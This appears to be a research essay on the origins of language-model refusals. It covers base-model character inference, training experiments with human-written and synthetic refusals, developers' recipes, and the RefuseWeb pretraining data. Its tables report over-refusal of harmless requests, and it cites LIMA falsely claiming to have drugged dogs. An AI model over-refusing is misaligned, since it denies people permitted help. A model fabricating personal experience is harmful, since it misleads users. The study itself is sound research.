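Šekrst also tested what models had learned from the two collections, using small versions of Pythia and OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. In 42,500 continuations, Pythia described itself as an AI 62 times, and a manual check found all 62 were accidental. OLMo 2 did so more often, but 74% of these self-descriptions came when the prompt was a story about a chatbot. When the prompt was a plain question and answer, the rate was 0.8%, so OLMo 2 had learned to write about chatbots but rarely presented itself as one by default.

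In another test, the models had to continue the sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have". OLMo 2 strongly preferred "access" to "feelings", presumably because people often write that they don't have access to something. The opening words are typical of a chatbot, but the model continued them with an ordinary human complaint. A base model may also be reusing ordinary human phrasing when it plays an assistant and says that it can't help.

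OLMo 2 did not respond like a chatbot to the plain prompt, even though its four trillion training tokens included some chatbot text. This could count as evidence against contamination, but the plain prompt labelled its parts "Q" and "A", as many human-written web pages do. Wang and colleagues used "User" and "Assistant", which are much more typical of chatbot transcripts. Even if a corpus contains only a few hundred transcripts, they may make up a large share of the documents that resemble a prompt with those labels.

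### Which character the model imitates

The effect of the labels makes more sense if a base model's first task is to work out who is speaking. Nothing in "User" and "Assistant" settles whether the next words belong to a chatbot, a shop assistant or a character in a play. If c stands for a possible speaker, the chance of a refusal is

P(refusal | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) × P(refusal | c, prompt),

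where the sum runs over all the speakers that fit the prompt. The model doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but a good predictor of text should behave roughly as if it did. In the invented figures below, a description of a helpful AI changes only the weights of the speakers, and each speaker is as likely to refuse as before.

| Speaker | Chance of refusing | Weight with plain labels | Weight with a description of an AI assistant |
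|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| Human helper, such as a clerk | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Anyone else | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| Overall chance of refusal | | 18% | 75% |

The description raises the chance of refusal from 18% to 75% without mentioning refusal, much as it did for Pythia. Chatbot transcripts in the training text would have a similar effect even with plain labels, because they make "Assistant" more likely to mean a chatbot and make that chatbot more likely to refuse.

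A remark in the discussion of the 2024 post suggests that a base model would expect fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". A researcher could easily test this by keeping the harmful requests fixed and changing only the label on the reply, from "Assistant" to "Henchman", "Pharmacist" or "Librarian". If the refusal rate changed with the label, the model would have learned which people refuse, not only which topics tend to be met with an apology. Kissane and colleagues did replace the label "model" with "assistant" in Gemma 2, but they also changed the punctuation, and their aim was to get sensible replies.

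One weakness in this argument for natural precedents is that human assistants in novels and office memoirs mostly do what the boss asks. The librarians in field tests were also less willing to refuse than the word "scruples" suggests. If base models predict that an assistant will refuse half of all harmful requests, they may have learned this from how people write about good conduct, since records of actual conduct would support a lower figure.

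The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made a broader argument about this character in the 2025 essay *the void*. When researchers at Anthropic wrote their fictional conversations with an AI assistant in 2021, a model had almost nothing similar to imitate, so the character was badly underspecified. According to the summary of the essay in *Jan's Shortform*, the character became better defined only as text about AI assistants entered the training data of the next models.

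If that is right, Pythia and LLaMA 1 had no real AI assistant to copy, and their refusals must come from people or from imaginary machines, of which human authors had written many. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), an astronaut asks the computer HAL to let him back into his ship, and HAL answers, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." People have quoted the line ever since, and it has both the apology and the claim of inability that later became familiar from chatbots. A phrase count would score it as a refusal, which is correct because HAL could open the doors. But the request is harmless and HAL refuses in order to kill him, so the line is a precedent for the wording of chatbot refusals but a very poor one for their grounds. Voice assistants such as Siri were another source. They were well known for misunderstanding people, which may have contributed to Pythia's incompetent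 refusals once the prompt mentioned an AI.

One reader of nostalgebraist's essay pointed to another early source, AI Dungeon, a text game built on a language model. From December 2019, players could write their own scenarios, and a friendly, helpful AI was a popular one. These scenarios fill a little of the gap in the record, but a few of them would hardly teach a model when to refuse.

Readers also disagreed about how much a base model's expectations matter. One argued that post-training largely determines which character emerges, because it affects a model far more than a few extra pretraining documents do. Another replied that many different characters would give the same answers during post-training, so the earlier text can still influence which one the model adopts. They were discussing stories about dangerous AI, but the disagreement applies equally to refusals. If a company trains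 two assistants to decline the same thousand requests, one may decline because it expects harm, while the other has learned a list of topics. They could respond differently to the next request, and pretraining may have made one of these ways of deciding easier to learn.

Experiments that change the training text could settle more of this than further tests of finished models. Wang and colleagues ran one on a different behaviour. Olmo 3 often begins its mathematical reasoning with "Okay", and the researchers replaced that word with "chicken" throughout a mid-training mixture and trained the model again. When they started its answers with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited text. The edit traced a habit of the model to particular documents, which counting phrases could not have done. They did not run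 a similar experiment on refusals, which would involve removing the chatbot transcripts and synthetic dialogues from Olmo's training text, training it again, and seeing how many of the 200 unsafe prompts it still declines.

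## Training experiments with human-written text

A base model's refusals are hard to trace to their source because its training text is enormous and usually unpublished. Post-training data is much smaller, so researchers can say where each example came from. They can train a base model on answers that people wrote for other purposes, then test whether the resulting assistant declines harmful requests. Researchers have used forum posts, web pages and even Victorian letter-writing guides to help teach models to answer requests, but the refusals in these experiments mostly came from other sources.

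### Forum answers and web pages

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the largest version of LLaMA 1 on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 of these from websites: 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems that Reddit users had written in response to prompts. They wrote another 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The examples included 13 toxic or malicious requests, and for each the researchers wrote a reply that partly or fully declined and explained why.

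They then gave the model, also called LIMA, 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of its replies safe. LIMA replied safely to six of the ten prompts that had malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it helped a user who wanted to drug a neighbour's dog to stop it barking at night. LIMA recommended a sedative and falsely claimed to have used it on dogs before, a claim that a forum member might make truthfully.

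With only ten prompts, six of which got safe replies, the true rate of safe replies could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. The researchers also did not train a version without the 13 refusals, so the test can't show whether LIMA's caution came from those refusals, the forum answers or pretraining.

The researchers propose that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training only teaches it which style to answer in. If so, 13 refusals could be enough because the model already has some idea of what people refuse. In a different experiment, LIMA often lost track of long conversations until the researchers added just 30 dialogues to its training data, which raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. They wrote ten of the dialogues and adapted the other 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, editing them to sound like an assistant.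 A developer could adapt human refusals in the same way.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, used far more natural text. Most web pages would be a good answer to some request that nobody wrote down, so the researchers trained a model to infer the request from the page. Given a page about diamond cuts, the model produced the instruction "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." The researchers then had a model rate 502,000 of these pairs of instructions and web text, and kept the best 42,000 or so.

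They trained LLaMA 1 on these pairs, which matched natural web pages with synthetic requests, and on 3,200 examples from OpenAssistant. People wrote the OpenAssistant conversations to train a chatbot, so those examples are not natural precedents. The resulting model, Humpback, scored higher than LIMA on a common automatic test of helpfulness. GPT-4 preferred Humpback's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 84% of the time, compared with 63% for LIMA's.

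Refusal was a side issue in this study, and the researchers had not deliberately included any examples of how to handle hostile requests. They tried 30 sensitive prompts and found that Humpback tended to answer cautiously or even refuse, but they didn't report how often. When a bullied student asked for help getting revenge, Humpback sympathised and suggested telling a trusted adult and keeping a record of the incidents. It offered no plan for revenge, though it didn't explicitly refuse.

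During training, the researchers labelled the OpenAssistant examples "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant" and the web pages "Answer with knowledge from web search". Humpback tended to reply more safely when its prompt contained the first label. It may have learned caution mainly from the OpenAssistant examples, or the words "AI Assistant" may have led it to imitate a more careful speaker, much as a description of an assistant made Pythia refuse more often.

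Both projects also filtered out many possible refusals, probably unintentionally. Zhou, Liu and colleagues discarded Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or written in the first person, which would exclude both "Don't do this" and "I won't help you with that". Li, Yu and colleagues dropped passages that were under 600 characters or had a navigation word such as "forum" in the heading. Their rating step may have removed more, since a model that rates how well a passage answers a request could easily give a refusal a low score.

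A developer looking for human refusals would have to relax these filters, but could still use backtranslation to replace lost requests. For example, a letting agency might explain on its website why it never writes references for people who haven't rented from it. A model could read that page and generate a request for a fake reference, so that only the request would be synthetic.

### Why votes seldom favour a refusal

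Preference pairs can also come from forum votes, as they did for Askell and colleagues in 2021 and for the Stanford Human Preferences dataset.

A scoring model usually learns from such a pair by minimising

−log σ(s(a) − s(b)),

where a is the reply with more votes, b is the other reply, s is the score that the model gives a reply, and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Each pair therefore raises the score of the more popular reply relative to the other, whatever made it popular.

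Suppose a man asks a gardening forum how to kill his neighbour's tree without getting caught. A joke gets 240 votes, a working method gets 85, "Don't, you could end up owing him thousands" gets 60, and "That's illegal" gets 4. Of the six possible pairs of replies, a refusal wins only the one that contains both refusals. The method beats both refusals, so a scoring model trained on these pairs would learn to score helping above declining.

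The joke's success is realistic, since Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that witty or sarcastic comments on Reddit often get more votes than serious ones. They therefore chose their Reddit examples by hand and used no answers from r/AskReddit. Stack Exchange votes are a better guide to quality, but they mostly reflect how well a reply answers the question, and a refusal doesn't answer it.

Moderation makes useful pairs of replies even rarer. A scoring model can learn that declining is better than helping only from threads where both a refusal and the harmful answer survive and the refusal has more votes. Strict moderators delete the harmful answer, so there is nothing to compare the refusal with. On a lightly moderated forum, the answer stays up and may get more votes than the refusal. Readers who disapprove of the request may also just downvote the question, which does not show which reply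 they prefer.

Hired raters can have a similar bias. When Zhou, Liu and colleagues compared LIMA with other models, they told raters to imagine having asked the question themselves and to choose the answer that best satisfied their need. A rater who imagines being the man with the tree will probably choose the answer that gives the method, although the neighbour, who isn't asked to rate the answers, would prefer the refusal.

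A refusal can win the vote when readers dislike a request more than they want to see it answered. On a legal advice forum, the warning about owing thousands might easily get the most votes. Pairs like that would be valuable, but a developer would have to find the harmful requests and check which reply got more votes. Votes are attractive mainly because they provide labels without this work.

### Learning from refusals without their requests

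Many human refusals survive only without the request they answered, for example in a memoir or under a deleted post. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested whether a model can learn from answers alone. Ordinary training on demonstrations raises p(y | x), the probability of an answer y to a request x. Their method, response tuning, trains the model only on a marker for the assistant's turn followed by the answer. This raises p(y), the probability that an assistant would give that answer when no request is specified.

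The models still learned to answer requests. After training on LIMA's answers alone, Llama-3.1-8B gave acceptable replies to 87% of 805 test instructions, compared with 93% after training on requests paired with answers and 5% before either kind of training.

To test refusals, the researchers took 1,000 answers from LIMA or one of two other datasets and mixed in 100, 200 or 500 refusals. The refusals came from an existing safety dataset and were not natural. One example apologises "as an AI language model" and says it cannot explain how to commit a crime. The researchers then tested the models on unsafe requests from four collections and on harmless requests worded to resemble unsafe ones. Another model counted a reply as a refusal if it did not try to provide what the user wanted.

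The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with LIMA's answers.

| Refusals added | Unsafe requests refused, trained on pairs | Unsafe requests refused, trained on answers only | Harmless requests refused, trained on pairs | Harmless requests refused, trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 38% | 6% | 12% |
| 100 | 72% | 56% | 12% | 23% |
| 200 | 80% | 72% | 14% | 25% |
| 500 | 77% | 85% | 13% | 29% |

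In the last row, refusals made up a third of the training answers. After training only on these answers, the model refused 85% of the unsafe requests and 29% of the harmless ones. If its answers hadn't depended on the request, it would have refused about a third of each. No training example paired a request with a refusal, so the model must have already learned which answers fit which requests.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how this could work. If R stands for a refusal, then for any request x

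P(R | x) / P(not R | x) = [P(R) / P(not R)] × [P(x | R) / P(x | not R)].

Response tuning changes the first factor on the right, which measures how common refusals are in general. The second factor is how much more often a request like x comes before a refusal than before other replies, which the model would have to learn in pretraining. With 500 refusals and 1,000 other answers, the first factor is 0.5. A refusal rate of 85% implies that the second factor is about 11 for unsafe requests. The same value predicts refusal rates of 53% with 100 refusals and 69% with 200, close to the measured 56% and 72%. The formula is less accurate for the harmless requests, where it predicts 8% and 14% but the model refused 23% and 25%.

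The study supports the idea that pretraining teaches a model a good deal about harm. But most of the added refusals named the kind of request they were declining, which also gave the model clues. A model that learns to say "I cannot explain how to commit a crime" only has to recognise when a request is about committing a crime. An and colleagues chose refusals that gave reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether a refusal like "I can't help with that" would have worked as well.

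The models' prior knowledge may not have come from people either. All four base models date from 2024, and their developers have not published the pretraining text, which could include chatbot refusals. An and colleagues confirmed with OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, that training on answers alone can produce a model that follows instructions. That check ruled out earlier training on their chat format, but OLMo-7B's training data could still contain chatbot refusals in other formats.

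The results also varied between models. With 500 refusals added to LIMA's answers, Gemma-2-2B refused 35% of unsafe requests after training on answers alone, compared with 69% after training on pairs. With answers from another dataset, the corresponding rates for Mistral-7B were 49% and 89%. The researchers report that refusal rates after training on answers alone approach those of ordinary training, which is true of their better cases but not of these two.

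Even so, missing requests look like less of a problem than before. A memoirist might write, "I told him I wouldn't fake the invoice, because the company would be paying for work nobody had done." This might teach a model to decline similar requests, even though it doesn't quote the man's exact words. A notice that says only "Removed under rule 4" would not, because it gives no hint of what the poster wanted. However, training without requests leads to more over-refusal, which was about twice as common in Llama after training on answers alone.

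An and colleagues also tried a version without training, putting four sample answers, including one refusal, in the prompt. Base models handled both safe and unsafe requests about as well as when the prompt also contained the requests that the samples answered. But the prompt also included instructions not to produce harmful content and permission to decline some topics, so the sample refusal may not be the reason for this result.

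In a third experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 passages from news articles, after GPT-4o tidied the text and made its tone friendlier. Although none of the passages answered a request, the model's average quality rating rose from 2.1 to 3.2 out of 5. Ordinary prose edited this way can apparently teach a model much of how to answer requests. The researchers did not test whether this model refused any requests.

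### Assistants taught from old books

A model trained only on text from before computers would avoid most doubts about chatbot text in its training data. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases.

They also wanted to turn it into an assistant without copying modern ones. They first made pairs of requests and answers from old reference works with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals (such as *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* from 1859), letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. These books are natural text, and some may contain refusals. A letter-writing guide is likely to show how to politely turn down an invitation or a request for a loan, but less likely to show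 how to answer a request for help with poisoning someone.

The researchers used modern models for much of the remaining training. They generated prompts for tasks such as summarising a document, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's replies. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale during this stage. In the final stage, the researchers trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this feedback made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. An earlier version answered in bulleted lists, like a modern web article, after the same kind of training.

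Levine and colleagues report no refusal results. If the finished talkie declined to help with a forgery, nobody could tell whether it had learned this from text written before 1931 or from Claude. The base model would be better for such a test, although its training text includes some later writing. It can give some details about the Second World War, presumably because some documents were misdated or had modern introductions.

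Levine and colleagues also trained what they call a modern twin, a model with the same design but trained on recent web pages. Giving both base models the same harmful requests would show how much more often the modern one refuses. The requests would have to make sense in 1930, so they could involve blackmail, forgery or poisoning, but not malware. A difference could come from chatbot text or from other changes in what people write, and further tests would be needed to separate the two. If the older model refused just as often, that would be good evidence that refusals have a precedent in human-written text.

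In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) kept modern influence out of the answers more strictly. They trained their 7-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. For post-training, they built each answer from a passage in an old document, using only words from that passage and common function words such as "the". Claude wrote the requests for a first set of 1,000 request-answer pairs, and a version of TypewriterLM wrote those for a larger set of about 288,000. Modern models chose which pairs to keep in both sets.

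They also made 30 longer dialogues. Half are from British parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864, with members' exact words as the assistant's lines. Parliamentary records are a promising source of refusals because ministers sometimes decline a member's request, and the records include both speeches. But the ministers' reasons would often be unsuitable for an assistant, which has no cabinet papers to keep secret. The court proceedings in TypewriterLM's pretraining text might contain more relevant cases, such as a witness who says he refused a friend's request to pass a forged banknote. But such testimony would only describe a refusal, and the court would have recorded it mainly because somebody else committed the crime.

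The main tests of TypewriterLM measured its knowledge of history and its ability to follow instructions, but not whether it refused requests. Luo and colleagues warn that the model may produce content that people now find offensive, and they plan to add guardrails to future public releases, which suggests they don't expect old text alone to make a model safe by modern standards. But a model could repeat the prejudices of 1913 and still refuse to help with a murder, so the plan is weak evidence about whether TypewriterLM would decline harmful requests.

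### The missing comparison

None of these studies directly compares human refusals with synthetic ones. To compare them, researchers would train three copies of one base model on the same helpful examples, adding no refusals for the first copy, synthetic refusals for the second and an equal number of human refusals for the third. Ideally, the second and third copies would learn from the same harmful requests, so that only the replies differed.

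An and colleagues have already run two of these three conditions. The table shows the range of their results across four base models, each trained on complete pairs.

| Source of the helpful answers | Unsafe requests refused, no refusals added | Unsafe requests refused, 100 synthetic refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, written by GPT-4 | 19–38% | 79–86% |
| Dolly, written by people to train AI | 13–22% | 77–89% |
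| LIMA, mostly from forums and how-to articles | 25–41% | 55–72% |

The LIMA models refused fairly often even with nothing added, but LIMA's own 13 handwritten refusals were probably still in its data, so this result doesn't establish that forum text teaches refusal. The three datasets also differ in many other ways, such as topic and length, and a fair test would change only the refusals.

Adding only 100 refusals raised the refusal rate by between 25 and 74 percentage points (last column). Even the cautious estimate for Reddit was about 1,800 usable pairs of request and refusal, which would be more than enough if training on human refusals worked as efficiently as training on synthetic ones. It would be harder to find these pairs and to cover the more serious kinds of harm.

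It would also be useful to train a fourth copy of the model on the same human refusals after an editor had replaced the reasons that do not suit an assistant. The unedited refusals might reduce harmful help as much as synthetic ones did, but leave the model telling users to read the forum rules. Human text would then be a good source of decisions about what to refuse, and only the wording would need work. If the unedited refusals had little effect and the edited ones worked well, the reasons would be the main obstacle. If neither set worked much better than training without refusals, the sceptics would have a strong case that human refusals differ too much from what an assistant needs.

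The choice of base model could bias the result. A model that has already seen many chatbot refusals might learn more easily from synthetic refusals because they look familiar. The base version of talkie or LLaMA 1 would be fairer, but a weak model may produce many incompetent refusals. TypewriterLM, for instance, correctly described and dated at most 6% of the pre-cutoff historical events it was asked about. Researchers could avoid this problem by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of equal difficulty. A model that can write a genuine letter from a bank should also be able to write a fraudulent one, so if it writes only the genuine letter, it has probably refused the other request.

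The researchers would also need to train each version several times. In one of An and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-7B refused 41% of unsafe requests after training on answers that included 100 refusals, but 29% after training on answers that included 200. Adding refusals is unlikely to make a model less willing to refuse, so much of that difference is probably chance. If the researchers trained each version only once, chance alone could easily produce a gap of the same size between human and synthetic refusals.

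## How developers produce refusal examples, and why

Developers have produced refusals to order from the start, without waiting for a direct comparison of human and synthetic ones. At first they hired people to write them, and now they mostly use language models. Their published accounts show how few refusals they use and give some of their reasons.

### From hired writers to language models

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022) describes an early version of this work, in which about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked the model's answers. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm when producing training data, so refusals were probably a minor part of that data.

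Meta asked annotators for refusals when it built Llama 2 (2023). They wrote prompts that might provoke a harmful answer, then wrote safe answers to them. Meta told them to deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, and add further information if possible. People wrote these answers to train an AI, so they are not natural precedents.

Meta also used a shortcut called context distillation. It put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of a harmful prompt and collected the model's more careful answer. It then trained the model to give that answer without the instruction.

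Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI (2022) had already described a method that left more of the writing to the model. The model answered a harmful request, criticized its answer based on a written principle, and then revised it. Anthropic trained the model on the revisions, and later used a model instead of people to pick the less harmful of two answers. Von Recum and colleagues point out that the instructions relied on vague words such as "toxic" and "harmful" and left the model to judge what those words covered.

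In OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment (2024), the model receives a more detailed policy with each request, the relevant part of OpenAI's safety rules. It reasons about these rules in writing before it answers, and another model scores the results. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains on the best examples, so the model learns to apply the rules without seeing them.

Within a few years, people went from writing refusals to writing rules for them. Von Recum and colleagues describe another OpenAI method from 2024, in which a model checks whether simple statements about a conversation are true, such as that it contains threatening language. OpenAI combines these checks into rules for rewarding or penalising the assistant's replies.

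### Refusals in public training sets

Companies keep most of their training data secret, so von Recum and colleagues looked for refusals in public datasets. They started with a few known refusals, searched for examples with a similar meaning, checked the results with a language model, and repeated the process. They found 8,650 refusals, and the table shows where most of them came from.

| Dataset | Refusals found | Who wrote the replies |
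|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 4,894 | Chatbots |
| OpenOrca | 1,315 | OpenAI models |
| Natural Instructions | 1,182 | Mostly people |
| ShareGPT | 884 | ChatGPT |
| Alpaca | 120 | An OpenAI model |
| Dolly | 27 | People |

Language models wrote about 86% of the refusals in the table. Many of the refusals in Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks, probably just mark a question as unanswerable. For Dolly, employees of the software company Databricks wrote about 15,000 requests and answers. The search found only 27 refusals among them. It may have missed some, but the employees made up the requests as well as the answers and had little reason to ask for anything harmful.

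The collection mixes "cannot" and "should not" refusals, and most belong to a few common categories. None of the requests concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which are among the harms that worry developers most. Few refusals are based on a developer's standing instructions, because most public datasets don't include such instructions.

Von Recum and colleagues generated 8,000 synthetic refusals for each of 13 categories to train a program that sorts refusals by type. Eight categories were kinds of "cannot", such as missing context or lack of a skill, and five were kinds of "should not", so 64,000 of the 104,000 examples concern inability. That proportion reflects how the researchers divided the categories, not how often either kind of refusal occurs.

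Datasets for training assistants also mix refusals about harm with refusals for other reasons. For *Refusal Tokens* (2024), Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues used CoCoNot, which has about 10,000 refusals in five groups. Only the "safety" group is clearly about harm. The others include incomplete questions, requests the model has no means to fulfil, and questions that treat the model as a person. A developer who adds a refusal dataset may therefore teach a model a good deal about missing information.

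Many refusals in the public datasets also give no reason. When four people independently sorted 501 refusals, all four chose the same single category for only about 27% of them. Von Recum and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to vague refusals, which forced the annotators to guess the reason from the request. They also mention that some public datasets deliberately leave out refusals because their creators want models that refuse less than commercial ones.

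### Two documented recipes

According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA produces training examples by wrapping unsafe prompts in extra text that steers a model towards a safe reply, much as Meta did with Llama 2. A classifier then filters the replies for safety.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model that reuses this data. The first stage of the model's post-training includes about 4,000 safety examples, with prompts from four existing collections, alongside about 791,000 examples of following instructions and 822,000 conversations in which the assistant uses software tools. Safety examples make up about 0.25% of these three groups combined, and a smaller share of the whole stage, which also includes mathematics and code.

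The 4,000 examples fall within the estimated range for usable request-refusal pairs on Reddit, so the subjects of human refusals again look like a bigger obstacle than their number. NVIDIA may use additional safety examples in later stages of training.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on safety training in many languages, describes a different method. The researchers began with public instruction data and deleted every reply that opened with a refusal, so the data contained few refusals other than those they added afterwards. For part of the later training, they had the model generate three answers to each harmful prompt. If these included both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the researchers made those two a preference pair, with the refusal marked as better.

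The paper calls these refusals "natural" only because the model produced them without an instruction to refuse. No person wrote either answer, so the refusals are not natural precedents.

This method depends on a model that already refuses some of the time. If p is the chance that an answer is a refusal, and every other answer is unsafe, the chance that three independent answers yield a pair is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p).

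A model that refuses half the time yields a pair for 75% of prompts, while one that refuses 5% of the time yields one for only 14%. The method therefore strengthens refusals that the model has already learned. If the model learned some of them from human text, human refusals have influenced the result even though the developer never collected any.

### Why developers write refusals to order

Developers rarely explain why they don't use human refusals, but they do explain why they generate synthetic ones. The clearest explanation is in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), which describes a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. NVIDIA generates training data for this model where a type of harm is scarce in its data, legally restricted, or unsafe for annotators to produce. It does so mainly for refusals and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

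The table separates stated reasons from those that are only inferences.

| Reason | Basis |
|---|---|
| To cover harms that are scarce in existing data | Stated in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* |
| To spare annotators from producing harmful material | Stated in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* |
| To match a written policy | Stated in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) |
| To give consistent answers | Stated in *Nemotron 3 Super* |
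| To include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Stated in *How I Aligned Your Model* |
| To keep each request with its reply | Inferred |
| To revise the examples quickly | Inferred |

NVIDIA's reasons for its moderation model also apply to assistants. Annotators who write refusals have to read or invent harmful requests, some of them disturbing. Even keeping realistic examples involving child sexual abuse may be illegal. A model can generate the examples with much less human exposure, although someone still has to check their quality.

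Refusals that fit a developer's policy are harder to find in human text. People on forums follow their own consciences or the local rules, and librarians would answer many questions that a developer's policy forbids answering. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes an explicit response policy as the main advance in its safety data over the earlier Nano model. The training examples separate reflection on the safety guidelines from the final answer, which should follow the policy without needlessly mentioning it. NVIDIA also wants its model's answers to be consistent, whereas human refusals vary widely in tone.

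Harmless lookalikes are easy to generate because a model can base them on the harmful requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* used a model to rewrite short harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, keeping sensitive words where they fitted. In an invented example, "Write a text from a bank asking for a customer's PIN" becomes "Write a text from a bank warning customers never to share a PIN". Without the harmless versions, almost all the short requests beginning "Write" or "Explain" in the safety data would have been paired with refusals, and the model trained on that data might have learned to refuse short requests.

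Developers also test whether models refuse harmless prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports results on 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, all worded to mislead a model. One model in the comparison refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones, a fault that testing on harmful prompts alone would have missed.

Human text also contains some harmless questions that resemble ones to refuse, though the two rarely come in matched pairs. Wikipedia's volunteers, for example, may answer some questions about ibuprofen but not others. The CoCoNot dataset has only about one harmless lookalike for every ten refusals, so Jain and colleagues generated a more balanced set from news articles. It has about 2,000 questions on events after the model's training data ended, which the model should decline, and about 2,000 answerable questions on earlier events.

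The weaker of the two inferred reasons is that synthetic refusals come paired with requests, which suits the usual post-training methods. However, An and colleagues showed that a model can learn to refuse from answers alone, and backtranslation can supply missing requests, so pairing is more a convenience than a necessity.

A better reason for generating refusals seems to be that developers can revise them quickly. Jain and colleagues observe that the criteria for refusing change constantly, and that what suits one use may not suit another. A developer that changes its policy can edit the instructions and generate a new set of refusals. OpenAI's move towards safe completion, for example, required a different kind of answer to many of the same requests. A developer relying on old forum threads would have to search them again for replies that fit the new policy.

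Jain and colleagues propose a way to adjust a model without retraining it. During training, they put a marker at the start of each reply to show whether it is a refusal or an answer. The finished model then refuses a request x only if

P(refusal marker | x) > T,

where T is a threshold that the developer can change at any time. A higher threshold means fewer refusals. The method needs a label for every training reply, which is easy to provide if the developer wrote the refusals to order, but takes extra work with text from a forum.

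Most of these reasons are about controlling the examples and would still apply if human refusals were plentiful. Only the point about scarcity is directly relevant to the dispute, and it concerns the data available to NVIDIA for certain harms. It doesn't show that anyone searched human writing for refusals and failed to find them.

### How RefuseWeb turns harmful pages into refusals

Most developers add refusals in post-training, but Maini and colleagues put them into pretraining. They made their collection of refusals, RefuseWeb, from ordinary web pages in four steps.

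The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample of the pages for harm, from 0, for text suitable for children, to 5, for material such as violent threats or instructions for illegal acts. They then used two cheaper programs to rate many more pages and kept the higher of the two scores. This combination still missed about a quarter of the test pages that GPT-4o-mini had rated 3 or above. False alarms were also common. One model they tried gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and possible radiation exposure.

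Next, a language model turned each page that scored 4 or 5 into a dialogue between a "User" and an "Assistant". In an invented example, a web page advises landlords to keep tenants' deposits by faking cleaning bills. The page contains no request, so the model makes one up: "Write me an invoice for carpet cleaning that never happened, so I can keep my tenant's deposit."

The assistant's reply then has to follow five rules.

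| Rule | How the invented reply follows it |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge the request without judging the person | "I understand that you want to cover your costs." |
| Clearly state an inability to fulfil it | "I can't write that invoice." |
| Briefly explain what is wrong with it | "It would charge your tenant for work nobody did." |
| Offer an alternative where appropriate | "If she damaged the carpet, I can help you write to her and ask for the cost of a real repair." |
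| Stay respectful and educational | The reply never calls the landlord a cheat. |

The second rule confuses unwillingness with inability. A model can easily write a fake invoice, so "I can't" here means "I won't". Maini and colleagues evidently know this, because the instructions for one of their tests define a full refusal as a statement that the model cannot answer "in the sense of will not". Training on RefuseWeb nevertheless teaches models to present unwillingness as inability, as the students did when they claimed to be unable to join the electric-shock study.

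Finally, the researchers replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher" to make the dialogues more varied and realistic. This could lead a model to expect refusals from many kinds of speaker, not only from an AI assistant.

Changing the names also hides where the text came from. RefuseWeb is public, so another developer could add it to a pretraining collection. A researcher who later found a teacher politely declining to help a student with fraud might take it for human writing, and searching for "As an AI" would not reveal the mistake. Maini and colleagues also turned the dialogues into articles about ethics, and in their instructions they asked for text that could naturally appear on educational websites. This is deliberate contamination, although they did it openly and for a good reason.

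RefuseWeb takes its harmful ideas from human-written web pages, but the model writes both the request and the refusal. The researchers selected pages for harmful content and never looked for refusals, so the dataset isn't evidence that the web lacks them.

### What the refusals added

Maini and colleagues tested their data by pretraining models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of text. After similar post-training, which included refusals, the models answered almost no harmful requests. But training on harmless material can weaken a model's learned refusals, so the researchers trained the models further on school mathematics problems and then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answered.

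| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Change from the row above, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | – |
| Only the safest pages, with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| The safest pages and rewritten versions of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| All of that and refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| All of that and moral-education text | 20.0% | −5.1 |

Removing every page with any sign of harm made the model slightly worse. The researchers suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The filter may also have removed human disapproval, since an article condemning a fraud can get a high harm score for describing it. The rewritten pages would have put some disapproval back, because the researchers asked a model to explain why the material was sensitive or harmful. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but both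 imply that human writing about harm helps a model even when it contains no refusals.

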